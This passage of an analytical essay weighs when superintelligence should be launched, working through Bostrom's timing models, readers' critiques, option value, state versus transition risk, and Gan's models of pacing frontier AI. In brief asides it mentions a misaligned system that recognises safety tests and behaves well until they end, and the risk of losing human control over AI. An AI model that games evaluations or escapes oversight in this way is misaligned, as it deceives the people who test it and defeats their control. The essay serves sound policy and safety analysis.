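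The analogy is right that refusing AI does not make anyone safe from death, but it exaggerates the urgency. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years. A closer comparison would be a healthy 35-year-old who could have the operation at any time in the next few decades, and who has good reason to wait, at least for a while, because surgeons keep getting better at it.

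Bostrom's first model leaves out waiting and compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die in accidents, for example, but they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

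(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 97%.

The general formula also allows for a change in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

Here m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 40 years means m<sub>0</sub> is 2.5%.

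The table applies the formula to several medical outcomes. The first two rows use the rough gains in life expectancy given earlier for curing cancer and halving death rates, and the last two are Bostrom's own cases.

| Medical result of success | Years left on average | Risk cutoff | Cutoff if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cancer cured | 43 | 7% | 53% |
| Risk of death halved at every age | 48 | 17% | 58% |
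| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone keeps the death rate of a 20-year-old | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on ending ageing. Without that, the cutoff depends mostly on how much better life would become. If lives became better but not longer, the formula would reduce to 1 − q<sub>0</sub>/q<sub>1</sub>. For infinite wealth in Jones's version with γ = 2, this gives a cutoff of one in seven, the same as in his button example. Someone who uses the right-hand column has to believe that life could become much better than Jones's curve allows, which is easier to believe of a very poor person's life than of a comfortable one.

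### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. Let P be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that research lowers P at a rate of k a year. By waiting another year, a person gains that year of life and a safer launch, but might die before the launch happens. The best moment to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

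1 + k × P/m<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>0</sub> × (1 − P)/m<sub>1</sub>.

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + k).

The solution in Bostrom's Appendix A is equivalent. Progress in his model is continuous, so a risk that falls by 10% a year corresponds to a k of 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would add 28.5 years of expected life, 27.5 from greater safety and one from the year itself, and would subtract 28.5 years through the chance of dying before launch.

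If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. In this model, launching immediately would give each person an expected 700 years of life. Waiting raises this to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime.

The waiting times below come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
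|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% or less | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A reader who rebuilt the model found one misprint in the original table. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

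The faster safety improves, the less risk people should accept at launch, because a short wait then reduces the risk a lot. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, a year's wait lowers a 50% risk to 49.5%. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. Launching at a 50% risk makes sense here only because progress is so slow. Anyone who uses this model to defend haste therefore needs to show that safety research achieves little, a claim AI companies don't usually make in public about their own work.

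If the risk falls by 10% a year, increasing the life to be gained from 1,400 years to a million raises the formula's launch threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The change is small because a longer life raises both the value of a successful launch and the loss from a failed one. Another reader, who complained that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, wrongly expected that with a million years the answer would nearly always be to launch immediately. A smaller medical gain changes the threshold much more. If success brought 60 years of life instead of 1,400, people should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, which would take almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50%.

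The more serious weakness of the basic model is its yearly death rate of 2.5%, which makes short delays look much more deadly than they would be. The rate gives the right life expectancy of 40 years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. At that rate, about 550,000 of the world's eight billion people would die each day, more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8% lowers the formula's launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, which raises the threshold a little, but from a starting risk of 50% the best wait is still more than 15 years.

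### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how they change the answer when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19% | 9.4 years |
| each later year of life counts 3% less | 15% | 11.3 years |
| life after success is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
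| extra years matter less in a longer life | 21% | 8.4 years |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success would then make life less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without discounting. If waiting brought no progress on safety, the highest acceptable risk would be 44% instead of 97%. So someone who cares moderately less about the distant future should find the promise of a thousand-year life much less persuasive.

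The promise of a better life after success favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point, however large the promise. If that life were ten times as good as life today, the wait would be 4.1 years. If it were infinitely good, the wait would still be about 3.6 years and the launch threshold about 34%. People who expect a wonderful life have a strong reason to make sure they reach it, and when the danger is falling by a tenth each year, waiting a few years improves their chances.

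The effect of the discount rate also depends on how good life after success would be. If it is no better than life now, a higher rate lengthens the wait, from 10.4 years at 1.5% to 12.5 years at 5%. If life after success is twice as good, a higher rate shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life.

Ten extra years may also matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, which explains why few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. A life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. However, the estimate comes from studies of ordinary human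 lifespans, and nobody has ever had to choose between living 500 years and living 1,400.

Some people think life is full by about seventy, so that later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best waiting times significantly longer. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value another year of life, but not that they would want another thousand.

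### Reaching the harbour quickly

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed version separates the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it in their work. They will probably make the easiest discoveries first, so progress will slow again.

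In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The risk falls to 35% after 3.6 months and is still 26% after 1.3 years. That is the best time to launch, because further progress is too slow to make up for the deaths during a longer wait.

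Because of this pattern, the paper advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before releasing it fully, when each month of work reduces risk the most. Suppose AGI is ten years away, research meanwhile reduces a 50% risk by 5% a year, and progress after that follows the pattern just described. If nobody hurries and developers pause for 1.3 years at the end, they launch at a risk of about 16%. If they could build AGI immediately and paused for the same time, they would launch at 26%. In Bostrom's calculations, the faster route is still better.

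This result also depends on the inflated death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, a person now alive has about a 64% chance of reaching the longer life by the slow route and 72% by the fast one. At actual death rates, the chances are roughly 77% and 73%, so the slow route is better. Discounting and a better life after success favour the fast route, and with all the paper's assumptions included, the two routes are about equal. The case for pausing at the end is much stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand, because it depends only on the plausible claim that people learn most from studying the real system.

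Bostrom also models safety tests. The starting risk is unknown and could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. A system with an 80% risk therefore fails four tests out of five on average, while systems with risks of 10% and 20% are hard to tell apart. With such tests, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is available now, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system began at a 1% risk and 8.9 years if it began at 99%.

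Testing an AI system can make its launch safer or more dangerous. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results allow people to launch two years sooner. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on them. His model also assumes that tests cannot be fooled, but a capable system with bad goals might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

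### Present people and future people

All these models take a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice counts too. Extinction is bad on both views, but on a person-affecting view the loss is limited to the remaining years of about eight billion people, who would all die anyway, while on an impersonal view it also includes every later generation.

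In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that, on the impersonal view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because civilisation might last for billions of years and ten million is less than 1% of that. In the 2026 model, when the risk is 20%, cutting it by one point adds 14 years to each person's expected life and a year's delay takes away 27, so the cut justifies a delay of only about six months. With actual death rates, it justifies a little under two years.

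The two papers are compatible because they work out the consequences of different assumptions about who counts. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to include the impersonal view but left it out for length, and may never write that part. In the discussion below it, he adds that he would not call the person-affecting view correct or his overall view. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately.

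The paper also leaves out the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and other matters that Bostrom calls "arcane". It recommends no particular policy, because nobody can just choose when superintelligence arrives. A badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which a leading company uses its head start to take extra precautions, since that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He acknowledges that the best launch date would be earlier for old, sick and poor people than for young and comfortable people.

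### What do people want?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected early on, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may also want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit added that in the surgery analogy, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare decides on the operation without considering the patient's own wishes.

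Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice no matter who makes it, just as a surgeon's statistics can help a patient decide. He also pointed out that the paper does consider concern for relatives. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. On understanding the world, he said that most people already cannot explain how their devices work, and that AI might help them to.

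The reply about informing a choice is fair, but the surgery analogy still fails because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. The reply about relatives covers only people who are alive now. It leaves out the wish for people to exist after us, which Bostrom said belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

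Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly, comparing the paper's moral view to that of a sociopath who will sacrifice anyone to avoid dying. He argued that this view settles the answer in advance, because if only present people count and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should gamble almost everything on AI. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity might not have survived.

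Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend much more on services for people now alive than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to lead happy lives. The example is good because it separates the end of humanity from anyone's early death, and under the paper's model it would involve no loss.

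Other readers welcomed the paper. One argued that if possible future people count fully, more than 10<sup>23</sup> of them will outweigh the eight billion people alive today in every decision, so real people will hardly matter. This reader doubted that most people hold such a view, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the reader admitted that the case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. This argument is more cautious than the paper's, which allows a launch at quite a high risk.

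Even very little concern for the future changes the answer. The reader who found the misprint reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people wait eight months and expect to live 1,120 years. People who accept the 10% sacrifice wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The longer wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Every launch time in the original table moved at least four years later, and many moved 10 to 20 years later, though the extra wait achieves nothing where safety never improves. So someone can oppose haste without believing that future people matter as much as present ones.

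### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

The discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* included a separate objection to the 97% figure. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% another 1,400 years of life. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because it would probably leave no one to have children.

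Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that it ignores. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen at random and allowing a technology to continue, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery that kills most people also leaves the survivors far better off than the victims, which matters to anyone who dislikes unequal outcomes.

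The first part of this reply is a good answer to people who quote 97% as Bostrom's recommendation. But the critic pointed out that the later models can still favour launching when the risk is high. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also weaker for those who would launch the system knowing that it might kill everyone.

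Outcomes worse than death are a further problem. The commenter cousin_it noted that Bostrom's paper compares ordinary lives, very long lives and universal death, but not a future in which a few powerful people control AI and keep everyone else in servitude. Another reader answered that servitude would make no economic sense once machines did every job better, but cousin_it replied that powerful people may enjoy dominating others even if they gain nothing by it. The paper mentions only the more hopeful possibility that AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive. Because of that possibility, Bostrom thinks the tolerable risk of such AI might be higher than 97%, perhaps even 100%.

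Survival helps only if the survivors have lives worth living. Suppose half of all failures killed everyone and the other half gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the promised years were good. The cutoff in the simple model would then fall from 97% to 65%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but the possibility means that extra years of life cannot count as a benefit without some idea of who will control them.

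### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a much longer life. The paper does consider the possibility that medicine improves first. When AGI is already available with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls early to the level expected from superintelligence, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. Expecting a medical breakthrough could also affect the decision. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long.

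One critic complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. This gap matters because his main waiting times assume that medicine will not improve much without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such advances would make longer waits worthwhile, but said that progress had been slow so far. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to put any pause as late as possible. That reply partly supports his critics, because if less dangerous AI can extend lives, people have a reason to use it for that before building anything more powerful.

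Other readers suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still receive the benefits, and waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Some people may doubt that cryonics works. Others may want a very long life less than the models assume, in which case the promise of one should count for less in the decision.

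### Could waiting go on for ever?

In the basic timing model, the best time to launch is when risk falls to a fixed level, so a year of progress on safety brings the launch a year closer. The model therefore cannot postpone the launch forever, as one reader worried it would. The reader thought that if it favoured a three-year delay this year, it might favour another three years next year, because new people would have been born by then.

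Real decision-makers might still keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps finding reasons to wait another minute. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each group of leaders might also prefer to leave the danger to the next. He thinks competition would probably prevent such repeated delays, unless a single company, country or international body controlled the technology. Yet the same competition could prevent the pause he recommends before AGI is released.

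### How people might use the paper

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength. The paper's wording makes this more likely, because its abstract opens by stating without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and only later explains that the paper considers existing people alone.

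In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but the forum version has "plausible" instead of "clear". The weaker word is better, because the claim depends on whether superintelligence could stop people ageing, which is an assumption built into the models.

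## What is lost by waiting?

Waiting postpones the benefits of advanced AI, and people who die in the meantime never receive them. Extinction would deny them to everyone permanently. If humanity waits and then discovers that AI was safe, it can still deploy it, but nobody can undo a launch that killed everyone. Delay can still be the wrong choice, because tens of millions of people may die who would otherwise have lived.

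### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Suppose AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Counting only lives, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only some deaths, the required reduction in risk is proportionally smaller.

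| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.75 points | 13 years |
| half | 0.38 points | 27 years |
| a tenth | 0.08 points | 133 years |

The last column gives upper limits, since a delay is unlikely to remove the whole risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the limits are a tenth as long, which is 16 months if AI would end all deaths.

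These figures slightly overstate the loss from delay, because people who die while waiting lose something only if the launch would have gone well. If the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, their expected loss is halved, and the required cut falls from 0.75 to 0.38 points.

Delaying AI by a year would delay the cures it finds by a year, even if slow clinical trials mean those cures reach patients ten years after the AI arrives. But the count of lives lost to a delay should include only those that *more capable* AI would have saved, because doctors and drug companies can keep using existing models to help patients while developers hold back stronger ones.

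Counting lives also gives an 80-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, the people who died during a year's delay might each lose ten years of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead lowers the required cut in extinction risk to about 0.19 percentage points. If AI ended ageing, old and young would lose about equally long lives, and the required cut would return to 0.75 points.

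### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It can make waiting worthwhile even when going ahead at once looks like a good bet.

Suppose success gives each person 10 points and catastrophe takes away 90, so launching is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. The risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, and nobody knows which. The average is 8%, so launching now is worthwhile, with an expected value of 2 points. Now suppose a year of research would reveal the true risk. People could launch if it was 1%, which is worth 9 points, and refuse if it was 15%, which is worth 0. The average is 4.5 points, more than twice the value of launching now. Waiting would still be better even if the delay destroyed a tenth of the benefit.

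The gain from waiting a year disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, or if developers would launch regardless of what they learned. Economists who model new technologies therefore disagree mainly about how people learn. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Joshua Gans's model (2025), people discover harms only by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

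Each assumption suits some dangers better than others. Nobody can find out how a chatbot affects schoolchildren without letting some of them use it, and a school can withdraw it if the results are bad. But if a superintelligent system would kill everyone, using it is a useless way to find out. Researchers have to learn from weaker systems, which helps only if those systems are similar enough to the dangerous one. (Dario Amodei's change of mind about slowing down rests on his view that they now are.)

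In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can never scale back down. The firm captures more of the gains than society does, or bears less of the harm, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may go in each period, revised by the regulator as evidence arrives.

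The regulator sets the speed limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm can go slower, and usually does so because it has seen a reason for caution or expects to learn something soon. Society has more to lose than the firm, so it benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of all the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would always have reason to keep once the technology had advanced. However, they assume that the regulator can observe how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit perfectly, and that there is no foreign rival.

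*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes keeping options open without slowing AI development now. Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. A July 2026 appeal had a partly similar aim. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Preparation sacrifices little and delays no cures. But it preserves the option of stopping only if governments can recognise the danger and act in time, which is hard if AI improves very quickly in the final stage of development.

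### Two kinds of danger

Whether delay makes humanity safer also depends on the kind of risk. Transition risk comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, as it does in a world with nuclear weapons. Waiting can reduce transition risk by giving people time to prepare, but it prolongs exposure to state risk.

Some advocates use this distinction to argue that waiting is dangerous in itself. Bostrom writes that without superintelligence, humanity faces a continuing existential risk that seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. An aligned superintelligence could help counter new bioweapons or prevent wars. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls protection from other dangerous technologies the strongest argument for hurrying, because synthetic biology could one day allow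 anyone to cause an existential catastrophe.

Damon Binder published a simple rule for this trade-off in 2021. It looks only at whether humanity survives and ignores cures and wealth. People should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from AI falls at a rate of k a year and the other risks add up to λ a year, they should launch when the risk from AI reaches

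P = λ/(λ + k).

Bostrom's basic timing model gives almost the same formula, but with the death rate of individuals (2.5% a year in his model) in place of the extinction rate of humanity. Because that rate is far higher, people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher AI risk at launch. The table shows Binder's rule for an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 10% a year.

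| Extinction risk from other causes | The same risk over a century | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 5% | 0.5% | 37 years |
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 1% a year | 63% | 9% | 8 years |
| 2.5% a year | 92% | 20% | none |

If safety research makes steady progress, other dangers would have to be enormous to justify an immediate launch at a 20% risk. But if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, an immediate launch makes sense once other dangers exceed 0.25% a year, or about 22% over a century, which is high but not absurd. The longest waits in the table also depend on researchers keeping up the same rate of progress for decades, which is optimistic.

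*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes another reply to the argument for hurrying, called differential technological development: governments and researchers can slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, they could restrict the most dangerous synthetic biology research and fund better vaccines. This would gain time for AI safety without leaving humanity exposed to other dangers. However, AI itself may increase those dangers. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could make bioweapons easier to build or raise the stakes of a conflict between states, while any medical benefits would reach patients slowly. He therefore thinks death rates at that point are more likely to rise than fall, which is a reason to keep a late pause short.

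### Can faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the state-risk argument. Once a risky technology exists, people remain exposed to its risk even if progress stops. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so willing to spend more on safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

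Faster research can reduce total risk by shortening a dangerous period. Suppose humanity must spend 100 years with dangerous weapons before it learns to defend itself, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 18%. If research goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 9.5%.

Transition risk works differently. If humanity must carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take ten years or twenty. If rushed experiments are more dangerous than careful ones, going faster raises the total. So the strength of the case for speed depends on how much of the danger comes from living with existing technology rather than from building the next system. Someone who fears that the first superintelligence will escape control is mainly worried about transition risk.

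A separate problem with the claim about wealth is that states, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of an earlier version of this work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer during the Cold War, yet still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

### A model of a year's delay

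Several proposals would slow AI without stopping it. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four rules:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example, 70%) and for published safety research (25%);
- a ban on using models less than about nine months old to do AI research;
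- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the cap would be best if governments could run it well. It admits that 1% a month is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The monthly danger is

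(state risk + transition risk × speed of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>,

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by 0.69, the danger halves. In Gan's scenario, half of the danger comes from operating the current model and half from advancing to a stronger one. At full speed the whole process takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when progress is fastest and the models are most capable.

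The regulator caps the combined danger from three leading companies at about 5% a month and allows no stage of progress to arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, or about 17 months in all. The original 18 months plus the permitted 12-month delay give researchers 30 months, which is enough. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both limits.

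Gan then describes a policy that works in most of the remaining cases. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety. It then develops new models on its original schedule, delayed by a year. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

| Lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator must allow for (assumed value = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Value customers lose over five years | Catastrophe risk at that productivity |
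|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.57 | no | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | yes, with the cheapest version | 4.1% | 8% |

The 13% loss is spread unevenly over the five years, because customers receive no AI services for 30 months, including any that help doctors and medical researchers, and then recover. If the process took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%. In the version with the smallest loss, the company works solely on safety for only 7.5 months and then gives customers about 39% of its computing power.

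All these numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, which the group offered "for the sake of example". The group guessed that a good safety regime could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would achieve that. Gan therefore assumes, rather than shows, that a year of safety research would work. The model shows what would follow if it did, and how much room for error the regulator has. Gan considers the productivity of safety research the most important thing to measure.

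The 75% starting risk is also much higher than most estimates; in surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. Gan's limits on productivity stay the same if the starting risk is lower, because the model scales the danger and the cap together. If full speed carried a 10% risk, the same policy would leave about 0.6%. A one-year delay would then cut the risk by more than nine points, over ten times the 0.75 points needed to justify it if AI would end all deaths. So on a count of lives, the delay would be worthwhile even at a fairly low starting risk, provided that safety research is nearly as productive as Gan assumes.

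If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down raise the risk of catastrophe, because people spend longer with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing companies to do research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

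The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply later. The AI Futures Project and Bostrom prefer to slow down late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an immediate 12-month pause works best, cutting the risk from 75% to 15%, because everything researchers learn remains useful. If half of that knowledge becomes outdated and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts after nine months and cuts the risk to 27%. An immediate pause does almost as well, cutting it to 30%.

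Some safety gains require no delay in capability. In the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing the development of stronger models. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Companies that reject any slowdown could still do this.

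### Would a rival build it anyway?

A common objection to waiting is that someone else will go ahead, perhaps an authoritarian state, as Amodei fears. Winter and Bullock warn that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight.

Suppose a leading company's system carries a 10% risk of causing extinction today and would carry 6% after another year's work. If the company waits, a rival may overtake it with a system that carries a 15% risk. Waiting still lowers the overall risk of extinction if the chance of being overtaken is below about 44%. If the rival's system would be no more dangerous than the leader's is today, waiting cannot raise the risk. So the objection to waiting requires a rival that is likely to catch up and would release a more dangerous system than the leader's current one. Someone may also fear what a rival government would do with a system that obeyed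 it, but that concern is about power rather than extinction.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. But Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. China might also follow the American example, since its government has its own reasons to want safe AI. And American companies are not yet secure against foreign spies, so if they race ahead, China could steal the most powerful systems soon after they appear. If American companies used a slowdown to improve security, their lead might even grow.

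This reply supports a delay of about a year, not ten. The AI Futures Project thinks that only an international agreement could gain several years or decades. Amodei proposes to build up to one in steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company to check its safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments, and finally those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The last step will probably be the hardest, because each side must be able to check that the other is not cheating. (Models of how competing companies behave are the subject of a later section.)

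### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom worries that a short pause might become a permanent ban. This danger counts most against a pause for people who expect the most from AI. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction by five points but has a 2% chance of never ending. If AI would have ended ageing, a permanent ban takes almost as much from people now alive as extinction does, so the pause is worth only about as much to them as a three-point cut in extinction risk. If AI would have added just ten years to the 40 that people have left, a ban takes ten years from each person and extinction takes 50, so the chance of a ban matters much less.

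This worry also conflicts with the one about rivals. If rivals will build superintelligence regardless, one country's pause can't keep it from humanity forever. A permanent ban is a real possibility only if nearly every capable country takes part. Their agreement could include an expiry date or a limit on delay like the one in Gan's model, though governments can always extend a deadline.

Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause. When it ended, companies could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had paused. Bostrom suggests that, in the worst case, a pause could last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which no government could control. Gan finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company then catches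 up quickly and spends less time in the stages with dangerous models. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly transition risk. If haste also makes each step more dangerous, catching up quickly could be worse than never having paused.

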